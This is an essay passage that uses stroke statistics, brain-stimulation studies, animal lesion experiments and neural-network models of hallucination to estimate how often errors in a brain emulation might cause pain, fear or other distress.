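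### Pain after a stroke

Chronic pain is common among older people, even those who have not had a stroke, so estimating how much of it strokes cause requires a comparison group. In *Pain Following Stroke*, Klit, Finnerup and colleagues (2011) sent questionnaires to 964 people in Aarhus County, Denmark, about two years after their strokes, and similar ones to people of the same age and sex from the same area. They received usable answers from 608 stroke patients and 519 others.

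| Chronic pain that began in the past two years or so | Stroke patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| From stiff muscles or spasms | 17.4% | 5.2% |
| Headache | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| Shoulder | 15.1% | 9.8% |
| Other joints | 22.0% | 18.5% |
| Other pain | 22.9% | 13.5% |

Klit and colleagues attribute only the difference between the groups to stroke, about 10 people in 100, so the 39% is weaker evidence that brain damage hurts than it would seem on its own. The differences for the separate kinds of pain add up to more than that, almost 39 in 100, because many people had several kinds at once. When the researchers adjusted for depression, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance. That adjustment may go too far, though, because both stroke and pain can cause depression.

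Much of this pain starts outside the brain. A paralysed arm can strain the shoulder, and stiff muscles ache. A drug that many of the patients took to prevent another stroke may have caused some of the headaches. An emulation could have pain like this only if its simulated body had joints and muscles that could send pain signals to a working pain system.

Central pain is more relevant, because it results directly from damage to the pathways that carry touch, temperature and pain signals through the brain and spinal cord. Doctors examined the Danish patients whose answers suggested central pain and concluded that at least 7.3% of the survivors had it. Of those who did, 40% found cold painful, and about half found the light stroke of a brush unpleasant. Elsewhere, *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome* (Gulati, Sara and colleagues, 2026) reports central pain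 in 100 of 720 hospital patients, or 13.9%. A 2026 review, *Post-stroke pain syndromes in Africa*, lists estimates of 5% from Nigeria, 8% from Zimbabwe and 35.4% from a small group in Egypt, but describes all three studies as too small to settle the rate.

The risk of central pain depends on where the stroke occurs, which an average over all strokes doesn't show. In the London register, 37% of people who had strokes between 2004 and 2006, around the same time as the Danish patients, had lost some sensation. If central pain only follows damage that also affects sensation, and the two populations were similar, then about 7.3 / 37, or 20%, of patients with sensory loss developed it, and the rate for strokes that miss the sensory pathways is near zero. This calculation is very rough because it combines data from two countries, but an emulation's risk of central pain would probably depend much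 more on the location of a gap than on its size.

### Hallucinations, delusions and uncontrolled crying

The evidence on psychosis after stroke is thinner. *Poststroke psychosis* (Stangeland, Orgeta and Bell, 2018) found 76 usable studies, but 58 of them described single cases. Only three gave a rate for hallucinations and only four for delusions. The pooled estimates were 5.1% for hallucinations (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 9.7%) and 4.7% for delusions. The people studied were in hospitals, rehabilitation units and nursing homes, and may not be typical of everyone who has had a stroke.

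Their definition of a hallucination was also narrow. They left out simple hallucinations such as flashes, and any that patients fully recognised as unreal, that came only at night, or that were due to delirium. The 5% is therefore too low an estimate of how often strokes make people see or hear things that aren't there. It may be a better guide to distressing hallucinations, because people who don't realise they are hallucinating have more reason to be frightened. The most common theme among the delusions was persecution.

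Stangeland and colleagues report that about 8% of the patients with psychosis had no other prominent sign of a stroke, and doctors discovered the damage only when they investigated further. An emulation with a gap in the wrong place might likewise be convinced that someone was trying to kill it, even though it moved and spoke normally and passed most tests of accuracy.

Most of the patients with a recorded lesion had damage on the right side of the brain (106, compared with 19 on the left). The right hemisphere may be more important for keeping beliefs realistic. But damage on the left often impairs language, so some patients with left-sided strokes may have had delusions they couldn't describe.

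A more common positive symptom is uncontrolled crying or, less often, laughter. *Prevalence of pseudobulbar affect following stroke* (Gillespie, Cadden and colleagues, 2016) pooled 15 studies with 3,391 patients. The symptom affected 17% of patients in the first month after a stroke, 20% between one and six months, and 12% later.

A newer study gives higher figures, but the one for the end of the first year is unreliable. Broomfield, West and colleagues (2022), in *TEARS*, interviewed patients from nine stroke services and found uncontrolled crying in 27% after two weeks and 20% after six months. After a year they could interview only 83 people, of whom 12 (14%) had the problem. Adding an estimate for the missing participants raised the figure to 22%. That implies about 62 cases among the study's 277 participants, but 38 of those come from assuming that a third of the people who missed both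 later interviews were affected, and that fraction is based on three people. The 12% from Gillespie and colleagues is probably a better long-term estimate.

Broomfield and colleagues point out that patients often don't feel sad during these episodes. The damage seems to weaken the brain's control over the expression of emotion, so patients can look and sound miserable without feeling that way. But the condition is upsetting to live with, and the patients who had it were more anxious. Two weeks after the stroke, their median anxiety score was 8 out of 21, compared with 4 for the other patients.

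Seizures are also positive symptoms. They follow perhaps one in ten strokes. Many seizures involve a loss of consciousness, so their frequency doesn't measure how often people are distressed.

The table lists the main rates. The rows overlap, so they can't be added together, and they come from different groups of patients at different times after the stroke.

| Symptom | Cases per 100 stroke patients | When |
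|---|---|---|
| Weak or paralysed limbs | 62 | First days |
| Slurred speech | 45 | First days |
| Impaired language | 26 | First days |
| Loss of sensation | 25 | First days |
| Partial loss of vision | 21 | First days |
| Uncontrolled crying or laughter | 17, then 20, then 12 | First month, 1–6 months, later |
| Central pain | At least 7 | About two years |
| Hallucinations without full insight | 5 | Mixed |
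| Delusions | 5 | Mixed |
| Self-reported depression | 21 (6 in the comparison group) | About two years |

Losses are clearly more common, although the table exaggerates the contrast because it counts losses at their worst. Many improve over the following months, while central pain often starts later. The rates of central pain and psychosis are still substantial. If a surgical procedure caused central pain in 7% of patients, surgeons would use it only when the alternative was very bad.

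### Distress about the stroke

Depression is harder to interpret than central pain because it could be a direct effect of the damage or a reaction to it. The Danish researchers suggest that a stroke may disrupt the pathways that carry serotonin and noradrenaline from the brainstem, which would affect both mood and pain. But losing the ability to speak or walk, or being in constant pain, could also cause depression. In the Danish group, 35% of the stroke patients with new chronic pain reported depression, compared with 12% of those without it and 5.6% of the comparison group. New pain can't be the whole explanation, because even the stroke patients without it reported depression about twice as often as the comparison group.

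Having a stroke is also frightening. Across 18 studies with 1,815 participants, about 18% of people had post-traumatic stress disorder after a stroke. Broomfield and colleagues found that patients identified early on as having uncontrolled crying reported more intrusive memories of the stroke six months after it, and more effort to avoid reminders of it. An emulation wouldn't remember an error occurring if the error was there when it first ran, but it might be alarmed to wake up and find that it couldn't move its arm.

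Comparing stroke patients with people equally disabled by injuries outside the brain would help to separate depression caused directly by brain damage from depression caused by disability. If both groups were equally depressed, the disability would probably be responsible. Without such a comparison, the extra 15 cases of depression per 100 stroke patients are an upper limit on how many the brain damage caused directly, at least for patients like these.

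An emulation that was upset because its arm didn't work might feel better if its operators explained the problem and connected the arm correctly. An explanation would relieve central pain much less, because that pain would come from the emulation's own sensory circuits.

A person must also notice a disability to react to it. Some stroke patients don't realise that half of their body is paralysed, a condition called anosognosia, and they can be quite cheerful. A similarly unaware emulation could be seriously impaired without being distressed about it, while a less damaged one that understood its situation could be miserable.

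Stroke survivors rate their lives higher than their symptoms might suggest. Klit and colleagues asked stroke patients and a comparison group to rate their quality of life from 0 to 10. The median was 7 for the stroke patients, 8 for the comparison group, and 5 for stroke patients with new chronic pain. Losing part of the brain therefore doesn't usually make the rest of life feel terrible, though these ratings come from people who survived for about two years and could answer a questionnaire. They also had time to adapt, and many had people around them who cared.

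### Lesions that reduce suffering

Brain damage can also take suffering away. People with pain asymbolia can feel pain and say where it is, but it doesn't bother them. They may smile when a doctor pricks them with a pin, and they often don't pull away. Neurologists have linked the condition to damage in and around the insula, a fold of cortex beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. They know it from a small number of case reports, so nobody can say how often strokes cause it.

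Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. It might be the unpleasantness of the pain, or a more general concern for their own bodies, since some of them also fail to react to threats. On either view, the pain seems to lack the negative valence that Metzinger includes among his conditions for suffering. Surgeons have tried to produce a similar effect in people with severe, untreatable pain by destroying small areas of the frontal lobes or cutting their connections. Some of these people said afterwards that the pain was still there but troubled them less.

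Jackson's principle explains how brain damage can cause pain, by removing tissue that restrained it, or relieve pain, by removing tissue that helped make it unpleasant. The published rates probably understate how often relief happens. A patient with a new burning pain will usually tell a doctor, but one who minds pain less than before has little reason to mention it, and stroke clinics don't routinely test for it. The rate of 7 cases of central pain per 100 strokes therefore doesn't measure the net effect of strokes on pain.

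### Electrical stimulation of the cortex

An error could also leave a region too active. Electrical stimulation gives some idea of what that would feel like, although the current is artificial and lasts only a few seconds. When a person's epilepsy hasn't responded to drugs, doctors use stimulation to find where the seizures begin and which areas a surgeon should avoid.

Fox, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic network architecture predicts the effects elicited by intracranial electrical stimulation*, analysed 1,537 sites in the cortex of 67 patients. At each site, a neurologist raised the current until the patient noticed something or the current reached the safe limit. Patients noticed an effect at 573 sites, or 37%. The share depended heavily on what the area normally does:

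| Network | Sites | Share with any effect |
|---|---|---|
| Movement and touch | 291 | 55% |
| Vision | 182 | 52% |
| Salience (detecting what matters) | 210 | 50% |
| Dorsal attention | 71 | 39% |
| Frontoparietal (planning and control) | 169 | 32% |
| Limbic | 195 | 24% |
| Default (memory and daydreaming, among other things) | 419 | 21% |

Some of these reports may have been imaginary. When the neurologist only pretended to switch on the current, patients reported an effect 11 times out of 116, or 9.5%, although one patient accounted for five of the 11. If false reports were equally common at real sites where the current did nothing, the true overall share would be

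(0.373 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) ≈ 0.31

and the share in the default network would be about 12%.

Most effects in the sensory and motor areas were simple, such as flashes, tingling or a twitching foot. Emotions and memories were rare and came mostly from the other networks. Some were pleasant, as when one patient had an erotic feeling and another laughed and felt well, but other patients felt fear or nervous anticipation. Several effects were losses, such as suddenly being unable to speak or move the fingers, so stimulating the cortex can interrupt its normal activity as well as add to it.

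Fox and colleagues suggest why stimulating so many sites has no noticeable effect. Neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to similar features, so exciting them together resembles a natural signal. Neurons in areas such as the default network respond to complicated mixtures of things, and exciting about 500,000 of them at once probably produces activity that doesn't resemble any particular thought. If so, a fault that overexcited one patch of an emulation's visual cortex would probably make the emulation see flashes, while the same fault in its default network might have no obvious effect. But the patients were awake, so when stimulation had no effect, they were still having experiences and noticed no change in them.

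Over 12 years, another team delivered 4,160 stimulations through electrodes in every lobe of the cortex in 164 patients with epilepsy. Only about 58 of the stimulations (1.4%) caused pain. The painful sites were concentrated in a small region, the back of the insula and the cortex beside it. Destroying cells in the insula can apparently stop pain from bothering people, while exciting cells at the back of it can cause pain. An emulation's builders would therefore need to know whether an error there had made the region more or less active before they could guess its effect.

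These results suggest that distress is not the brain's usual response to interference. Stimulating random parts of the cortex would mostly produce no reaction, and would produce tingling or flashes of light much more often than severe pain.

### Fear and euphoria from the amygdala

Results differ for the amygdala, an almond-shaped structure in each temporal lobe that is heavily involved in fear. In *Integrative roles of human amygdala subdivisions*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) reviewed stimulation of the amygdala in 48 patients with epilepsy. After they excluded responses that resembled a patient's usual seizures or came with abnormal electrical discharges, 25 emotional responses remained. Of these, 22 were unpleasant, including fear, anxiety, anger, disgust and grief. The other three were happiness, tenderness and relaxation.

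This seems to support the smoke-detector argument, since activity in a threat system mostly produced alarm. But the 25 responses came from only eight patients, whom the doctors stimulated repeatedly, so one or two people could have strongly influenced the ratio. The other 40 patients had no emotional response of this kind. Zhang and colleagues also seem to have counted only stimulations that produced some response, so their figures don't show how likely a stimulation is to cause fear.

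Stimulating the amygdala can also cause euphoria. *Acute Effects and the Dreamy State Evoked by Deep Brain Electrical Stimulation* describes two people who felt it when doctors stimulated the basolateral part, the same general area that produced most of the emotional responses in the larger study. One laughed, saw places from his childhood and said he "could do this all day". The other said it was the happiest he had felt since the monitoring began. Two people are too few to establish how common this is, but their responses show that excess activity in a structure known for its role in fear doesn't always cause fear. The effect depends on which cells the current reaches, how strong it is and the person being stimulated.

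### From patients to emulations

A missing slice or pathway is the emulation error most like a stroke. A stroke patient's other circuits are mostly intact and shaped by decades of experience, as an emulation's would be if everything outside the gap were accurate. The stroke figures suggest that a single error of this kind would most likely cause a loss of function, and that it would directly cause distress in a minority of cases, with the likelihood depending on where the gap is.

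The figures can also replace some of the invented numbers behind the view that risk peaks in partly accurate emulations. There, the chance that experience would feel bad most of the time was 0.4 for a partly accurate emulation and 0.05 for an accurate one. Self-reported depression is an imperfect substitute, but it was 0.209 among the Danish stroke patients and 0.056 in the comparison group. Keeping the invented chances of experience, 0.3 and 0.9, gives

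- partly accurate: 0.3 × 0.209 ≈ 0.063
- accurate: 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.050

The peak remains but is much lower. If half of the extra depression came from reactions that an emulation wouldn't share, such as fear of another stroke, the first figure would drop to about 0.040 and the peak would disappear.

But an emulation could easily have more than one gap. If each gap independently had a 7.3% chance of causing central pain, the chance that at least one of ten would cause it is 1 − 0.927¹⁰, or about 53%. The true figure could be lower, because ten stroke-sized gaps would also be more likely than one to end consciousness or destroy circuits that pain requires. Gaps in a scan may also fall in different places from strokes, since their location depends on how the tissue was cut and imaged rather than on the arteries. A scanning method that often damaged the thalamus, for example, could cause central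 pain much more often than strokes do.

A more serious problem is that the data are poorest for the patients who most resemble a badly damaged emulation. Broomfield and colleagues left out people with significant language problems or without the capacity to consent. The Danish survey included only survivors who could communicate, and they had had milder strokes than those it missed. Respondents with worse strokes had more pain, which suggests that the survey underestimates pain. But some of the most severely affected patients may feel nothing, and a few who seem unresponsive are aware.

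The stimulation studies also sample the brain unevenly, because doctors put electrodes where they suspect seizures begin. They rarely stimulate the brainstem in these patients, although it contains closely packed circuits for arousal, pain and breathlessness. A current there might cause distress far more often than one in the cortex. Doctors also stop the current when a patient becomes upset, whereas an error in an emulation would continue until someone noticed it.

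Strokes and electrodes provide only weak evidence about the effects of a systematic error, such as inhibition that is too weak everywhere. A stroke leaves most of the brain working normally, and the intact parts can sometimes compensate, but a systematic error may leave no part intact. Single electrodes rarely cause pain, but this isn't reassuring because a systematic error could affect every part of the cortex at once. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, enough for 32,000 patches of 500,000 cells each. If 1.4% of those patches caused pain when overexcited, there would be about 450 of them, and an error that overexcited the whole cortex would reach them all. It would also reach the patches that suppress pain, those that produce pleasure and many others, and the result might be a seizure with no experience at all. The rate of pain from stimulating one patch at a time isn't enough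 to determine which of these effects would dominate.

Alcohol withdrawal is a closer parallel. Alcohol strengthens inhibition in much of the brain, and a heavy drinker's brain gradually compensates by becoming more excitable. If the drinker suddenly stops, inhibition is too weak for several days. Most people remain conscious, many are anxious, and some have seizures or terrifying hallucinations. These effects could not have been predicted from how rarely a single electrode causes fear or pain.

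## Which causes of positive symptoms an emulation could reproduce

Whether an emulation could have a particular positive symptom depends partly on whether the software includes the process that causes that symptom in people. For example, an emulation whose neurons couldn't slowly adjust would never go through anything like alcohol withdrawal. The most important processes here are release, irritation, homeostatic plasticity, and the filling in of perception from expectation. The evidence on them comes from animals, patients and small simulated networks, so applying it to emulations is an inference.

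### Rage in cats without a cortex

Release needs only an intact circuit, some excitation, and the loss of the circuit's inhibition. Suppose a circuit for rage becomes active when its net input exceeds 10. At rest, it receives 9 units of excitation, and the cortex supplies 8 units of inhibition. A light touch adds 2 more units of excitation. With the cortex in place, the touch raises the net input from 1 to 3, and the circuit stays inactive. Without the cortex, the touch raises it from 9 to 11, and the animal attacks.

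The physiologists Walter Cannon and Sydney Britton produced this sort of rage in cats in 1925 by removing the cortex and leaving almost all the grey matter beneath it. Cannon's 1928 lecture *The Mechanism of Emotional Disturbance of Bodily Functions* reports that the display began as soon as the anaesthetic wore off. The restrained cats lashed their tails, clawed, snarled and tried to bite. Their hearts raced, and their blood sugar rose to as much as five times the normal level. Cannon and Britton called this "sham rage". It could last two or three hours, perhaps because the cats were restrained, since teaching material from Columbia University describes the rage as fading quickly once the stimulus stopped. The rage was also undirected, and some animals bit themselves.

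Philip Bard then cut away more of the brain to find out which part produced the rage. The rage continued after he removed both hemispheres and the front half of the diencephalon, the region that contains the thalamus and hypothalamus. When he removed the back half as well, the spontaneous rage promptly stopped. Cannon placed the centre for rage in or near the thalamus, but later work pointed to the hypothalamus (Šimić, Tkalčić and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding Emotions*). Surgeons have since reduced pathological aggression in people by destroying tissue in the posterior hypothalamus, according to *Cost-benefit analysis*.

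Something similar could happen in an emulation with an intact cortex. *The limbic system* reports that destroying either of two small groups of nuclei, in the ventromedial hypothalamus or the septum, can cause rage in animals whose cortex is intact. A small gap in an otherwise accurate model could therefore cause rage. The symptom could appear as soon as the program started, because it requires no learning or slow chemical change.

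It does require excitation. If the resting excitation in the example were 0 instead of 9, then even without the cortex a touch would raise the net input only to 2, and the animal would not attack. Fly models that are quiet at rest likewise have no resting excitation.

Released behaviour isn't always unpleasant. Cannon mentions a report by the neurologist Vladimir Bechterev that cats and dogs that had just lost their cerebral hemispheres could respond to stroking, the cats by purring and the dogs by wagging their tails.

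### Whether the cats felt anything

Cannon thought the rage was probably unfelt. He argued that people are unaware of the brainstem reflexes that control their posture and pupils, so the circuits for primitive emotions probably aren't directly conscious either. He also pointed to surgical patients who sob, laugh or fight in the early stage of anaesthesia and later say they were unaware of the operation. Neither argument is strong, because people could be unaware of one brainstem process and aware of another, and the patients may have forgotten what they felt. Cannon and Britton nevertheless relied on this view, reasoning that an animal without a cortex could feel nothing and so needed no anaesthetic.

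The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp took the opposite view. *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience* argues that mammals still experience emotions without a neocortex, and describes experiments that traced the rage system in cats. Stimulating the amygdala made the cats aggressive only if the hypothalamus and a lower region, the periaqueductal gray, were intact. Stimulating the periaqueductal gray made them aggressive even without the other two regions. The experiments are good evidence that the periaqueductal gray can produce aggressive behaviour, but they don't establish that it can produce the feeling of anger. Šimić and colleagues write that Panksepp showed that animals without a cortex do feel anger, which seems too confident.

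Unlike the cats, people who cry uncontrollably after a stroke can say how they feel, and often they aren't sad. A clinical study, *Pseudobulbar affect*, supports the old explanation that damage higher in the brain disinhibits motor centres in the brainstem. If that is right, disinhibition can produce the outward signs of grief in someone who isn't sad. But the cats' rage came from the hypothalamus, which does much more than move the face, so the cats could have felt rage even if the patients don't feel grief.

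Another group of patients felt too much. The neurologist Henry Head described people with damage around the thalamus on one side who found pinpricks, pressure, heat and cold much more distressing on the affected side of the body. Pleasant sensations also became stronger. A warm test tube could cause intense pleasure, and music could arouse intolerably strong feeling. Head thought the damage had released the thalamus from the cortex's control.

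Release can therefore be felt or unfelt, probably depending on whether the released circuit produces a feeling or only its expression. An emulation could be in agony if a fault released a circuit that produces feeling, but might weep without being sad if the circuit produced only the expression. Its operators could tell which had happened by asking it, if its speech still worked.

### Tameness and panic

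Removing a different part of the brain makes animals tame. In the 1930s Heinrich Klüver and Paul Bucy removed both temporal lobes from macaques. *Preliminary Analysis of Functions of the Temporal Lobes in Monkeys* reported that the usual signs of anger and fear had disappeared. The monkeys also seemed not to recognise what they saw, examined objects with their mouths, reacted to everything in view and became more sexually active. This combination, now called Klüver-Bucy syndrome, includes positive symptoms, but the tameness is a loss.

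Klüver and Bucy did not produce the syndrome with smaller cuts, either by removing strips of temporal cortex from both sides or by cutting the temporal lobes' connections to the frontal and occipital lobes. Removing only one temporal lobe at most made a monkey somewhat tamer. Karl Pribram later traced the taming to the amygdala, as he recalls in *What makes humanity humane*. A ruined slice on one side of an emulation might therefore leave its fear mostly intact. Failing to recognise a cell type would be more likely to abolish fear, because that error would affect both amygdalae.

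Errors can interact, so a second one may reverse the effect of the first. According to *The limbic system*, an animal that has lost both amygdalae is placid, but also destroying its ventromedial hypothalamus makes it enraged. An emulation that seemed calm might likewise become enraged after another error, including one introduced by a repair.

Losing the amygdala doesn't remove all fear either. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) describes three women with a rare disease that had destroyed much of the amygdala on both sides. One of them, known as SM, had shown no fear of snakes, horror films or a man with a knife. Each woman took one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), all three gasped,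 tried to pull off the mask and said afterwards that they had panicked. They had not been nervous beforehand, unlike many of the healthy volunteers.

Only three of the 12 healthy volunteers panicked. The university's account suggests that an intact amygdala may normally inhibit panic, in which case the women's panic was partly a case of release. The numbers are small, though. Six of the 15 people panicked, and if amygdala damage made no difference, the chance that all three women would be among those six is

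(6 × 5 × 4) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 4%

The evidence is stronger that panic can occur without the amygdala. An emulation built without an amygdala to spare it from fear could therefore still panic if it received wrong readings from its simulated blood.

### Discharge without damaged tissue

In irritation, the discharge from injured tissue spreads to healthy areas, which respond as they would to a real signal. The injured tissue must be alive enough to fire, and the areas it excites must still work. *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (Reichert, Seriès and Storkey, 2013) gives the example of epilepsy, in which an irritative process is thought to cause hallucinations by stimulating the higher visual areas directly. After a stroke, seizures can begin within hours, or only after months or years. The psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin explained the voices of schizophrenia similarly. *Brain correlates of speech perception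 in schizophrenia patients with and without auditory hallucinations* notes that modern versions of the idea usually add the influence of expectation.

An emulation could reproduce the effects of an old injury. If the original person had epilepsy caused by a brain scar, an accurate scan would include the abnormal wiring around the scar, so an accurate emulation might have seizures too.

Wrong settings could have a similar effect. Suppose a simulated neuron drops to 7 millivolts below its resting voltage after each spike and drifts back with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Its threshold ought to be above the resting voltage, so that it stays quiet without input. If an error puts the threshold 1 millivolt below the resting voltage, the neuron fires each time it recovers, and the interval between spikes is

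20 × ln(7/1) ≈ 39 milliseconds

That is about 26 spikes a second, beginning almost as soon as the program starts. The discharge doesn't require learning or slow chemical changes. Such chemical changes help to end real seizures, so a model without them might go on discharging until someone stopped it. The emulation could be in pain throughout if the discharge were confined to a pain area, but it might have no experience at all if the discharge involved the whole cortex.

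### Neurons that adjust to lost input

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have lost some or all of their sight and have vivid hallucinations, but are otherwise mentally well. *Beyond Hyperexcitability* (Altieri and Battaglini, 2026) reports one pooled estimate that the syndrome affects about a fifth of people with significant visual impairment. After sudden sight loss, the hallucinations often take hours or days to begin. Homeostatic plasticity could explain the delay. Neurons in the visual cortex lose their input and fire less, so they gradually become more excitable to restore their usual activity, and eventually they start producing images by themselves.

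Reichert and colleagues simulated this with a deep Boltzmann machine, a network whose layers of on-off neurons can generate pictures as well as recognise them. One version learned from 60,000 images of handwritten digits and another from 60,000 images of squares and triangles. Each neuron switches on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(input + b))

where b sets its excitability. The researchers recorded how active each neuron normally was, replaced the images with a blank, and then repeatedly adjusted each neuron by the rule

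change in b = η × (normal activity − current activity)

where η sets the speed of adjustment. For example, take a neuron that is normally on 20% of the time, and suppose that blindness removes 2 units of its input. Its activity falls to about 3%. If η is 0.1, the value Reichert and colleagues used for the network that learned shapes, b rises at first by about 0.1 × (0.20 − 0.03), or 0.017, per round. A neuron adjusting on its own would need well over 100 rounds to make up the loss.

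At first the network represented nothing, even while its neurons were adjusting. Then its inner layers suddenly began to represent digits or shapes like those it had learned, although the input was still blank. Activity then recovered faster, presumably because the neurons that represented an image were exciting each other.

Networks trained without their highest layer couldn't generate proper images and never hallucinated, but a network with its first inner layer disabled still hallucinated. Similarly, damage to early visual areas can cause complex hallucinations in patients, but apparently not if the higher visual areas are also damaged.

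The same adjustment helped when the loss was partial. Reichert and colleagues turned 65% of each image's pixels black, which at first made the network much worse at representing what was in the image. After its neurons adjusted, a classifier could identify the objects from the network's activity almost as well as before. An emulation with homeostatic plasticity might repair many of its own errors in this way, but might hallucinate if an entire sense were missing.

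An emulation might hallucinate even with working eyes. When Reichert and colleagues showed their network one unchanging image, the neurons that represented it became less excitable and the others more so, until the network represented objects that weren't there. They say it is unclear how strongly such monotony affects real people, though there is some evidence that healthy people hallucinate when deprived of varied sensation. An accurate emulation in a bare virtual room could hallucinate for the same reason.

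Two other features of the biology, acetylcholine and learning, changed the result. The researchers represented acetylcholine, a neuromodulator, as a setting that gives signals from the senses more weight than signals from higher layers. When the setting was low, as it might be in a drowsy person, the hallucinations appeared after less adjustment. If the network kept learning from the blank input, it came to represent the blank correctly and could no longer hallucinate.

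The model explains the delay reasonably well, but it may not explain who hallucinates. Altieri and Battaglini consider lost input necessary but not sufficient, since most people with poor sight never develop the syndrome. They also describe a study that compared patients between episodes of hallucination with visually impaired people who didn't hallucinate, and found no consistent difference in the main excitatory and inhibitory chemicals.

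The hallucinations are often neutral or pleasant, but many patients still worry about them. In one set of interviews, 63% of patients feared that others would consider them mentally ill. A similar adjustment in the pain pathways would presumably be much worse. It might help explain why central pain often begins some time after a stroke, although this is an inference from a model of vision.

### Words heard in silence

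The Bonnet model could produce digits only because it had learned what digits look like. Learned expectations also help in ordinary perception. Speech is often unclear, and listeners use the previous words to guess the next one. If the sensory input is too weak, or the brain gives it too little weight, the person can hear the guessed word instead. *The Etiology of Auditory Hallucinations in Schizophrenia* describes people with hallucinations as giving more weight to their beliefs and less to sensory input than other people do.

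A simple formula shows how an error could change the balance. Let E be the expected loudness of a voice and S the loudness that the ears report, with weights u and v. The perceived loudness is

(uE + vS) / (u + v)

If the person expects a voice at 10 but the room is silent (S = 0), then a weight of 1 on the expectation and 9 on hearing gives a perceived loudness of 1, which is easy to ignore. An error that cut the weight on hearing from 9 to 1 would immediately raise the perceived loudness to 5, because nothing has to adjust first. These numbers are invented.

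Ralph Hoffman and Thomas McGlashan built a small network that learned to recognise words in unclear speech, with a working memory that held expectations based on grammatical sentences. McGlashan and Hoffman (2000), in *Schizophrenia as a Disorder of Developmentally Reduced Synaptic Connectivity*, describe what happened when they removed the weakest connections in that memory:

| Connections removed | Effect |
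|---|---|
| Up to about 30% | The network recognised more words |
| Above 35% | It recognised fewer |
| Above about 40% | It also "heard" words during silence |
| Well beyond that | It "heard" fewer words during silence |

A connectome is likely to have a similar fault, because small synapses tend to be weak and are easy for software to miss. An emulation could lose many of them without harm, then begin to hear voices after losing slightly more. The exact thresholds probably wouldn't carry over, since the network had only 148 elements, according to *Drs. Hoffman and McGlashan Reply*.

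Hallucinations were most common at an intermediate level of damage. Suffering would follow the same pattern if the risk peaked in partly accurate emulations, and the network's designers weren't looking for support for that view. However, the network's "voices" had no valence. In schizophrenia, voices are often insulting, but they can also be neutral or complimentary.

Changing the excitability of all the neurons in the memory eliminated the hallucinations without restoring word recognition. The review *Hallucinations* summarises a later version of the model, which also produced hallucinated words when the researchers changed its neurons to imitate excess dopamine. So an emulation's operators might be able to stop its voices by changing one global setting, even if they couldn't find the missing synapses. A wrong value for that setting could also cause the voices.

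Expectation could cause symptoms in an emulation that no longer learns, but only if the emulation contains what the original brain learned. The simple recipe for fly models might not preserve enough of that learning. A model built this way could still have seizures or released rage, but it would be less likely to hallucinate a sentence.

### What more realism would add

Short tests would miss some of these symptoms. An emulation that ran for a few seconds could show release, irritation or false perceptions from expectation, but its neurons would not have time for an adjustment that takes hours or days. This delay is in simulated time, so if the emulation ran at a hundredth of normal speed, hallucinations that took two days to develop in a patient would take 200 days of real time to appear.

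Making the model more realistic would therefore remove some errors but add some ways to suffer. Spontaneous firing would make an emulation more like a real brain, but would also supply the excitation that release requires. Homeostatic plasticity might correct inhibition that was slightly too weak, but it could also cause hallucinations if a sense were missing, or pain if pain input were missing.

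Leaving these features out isn't clearly safer, because some of them also end symptoms. In the simulation by Reichert and colleagues, a network without plasticity stayed silent when it lost its input, one with homeostatic plasticity alone hallucinated, and continued learning made the hallucinations stop. Builders who added homeostatic plasticity before continued learning could thus make an emulation worse for a time, which is one way uneven accuracy could be more dangerous than low accuracy.

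| Mechanism | What must still work | When it appears in animals or people | Could a model without learning or slow chemical change show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The formerly inhibited circuit and something that excites it | As soon as the inhibition is gone | Yes, if the circuit receives enough excitation |
| Irritation | Neurons that can discharge and the areas they excite | Hours to years after an injury | Not the biological process, but wrong thresholds could imitate it at once |
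| Homeostatic plasticity | Neurons that can adjust and, for complex images, the higher sensory areas | Usually hours to days after input is lost | No, unless the scan captured an adjustment that had already happened |
| Perception from expectation | Learned connections that can generate a percept | Possibly at once, if the senses lose enough influence | Yes, if the model contains what the original brain had learned |

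## Whether failing brains settle into distress

Someone could argue that errors would cause lasting suffering because they push a brain out of its normal state, and it then drifts until it reaches fear or despair, which sustains itself. Nobody seems to have made this argument in print. It would fail if damaged brains mostly stayed in their normal state, if distress soon faded, or if failing brains usually ended up asleep, comatose or in a seizure.

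### Damage that a network can absorb

Hinton and Shallice (1991), in *Lesioning an 'attractor' network*, damaged a small reading network and found that it degraded gracefully, like the simulated memory network that lost half its synapses. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep dyslexia*, explain how it worked. The network turned the spelling of a word into its meaning. It had learned 40 short words, such as CAT, COT and BED, and represented each meaning as a pattern over 68 features, such as having legs. From the spelling, it produced a rough first guess at the pattern, and feedback connections then pulled that guess towards the nearest learned meaning. Each meaning was therefore an attractor, and the rough guesses that settled on it formed its basin.

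Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added noise to the connection strengths. If the final pattern didn't clearly match any word, they counted it as no answer. One lesion cut every connection from the features to a group of units that helped clean up the guess. The network still read 40% of the words correctly. It gave no answer in the other 60% of trials, but in 92% of those its final pattern was closest to the right one of five categories (such as animals or foods), compared with the 20% expected by chance.

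Damaged networks also gave wrong answers, such as "cot" or "dog" for CAT. The damage had moved the boundaries between basins, so a normal first guess could fall into the basin of a neighbouring word. In an even smaller network that Hinton had built with Terrence Sejnowski, removing single units caused mistakes only 1.4% of the time, but 59% of those mistakes were the exact meaning of another word. A damaged network can therefore settle firmly into the wrong state. If emotions work similarly, which is an inference, an emulation might respond to a harmless sight with fully formed fear. The wrong words tended to resemble the right ones, though, so excitement might be more likely than calm to turn into fear.

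There is similar evidence from biology. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of the pyloric circuit, which drives a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Hundreds of thousands of versions produced a normal rhythm, although their synapses and ion channels had very different strengths. The builders of an emulation may therefore not need one exact set of values. But only about 2% of the versions worked, and a wrong value in one place is harmless only if the values elsewhere happen to suit it.

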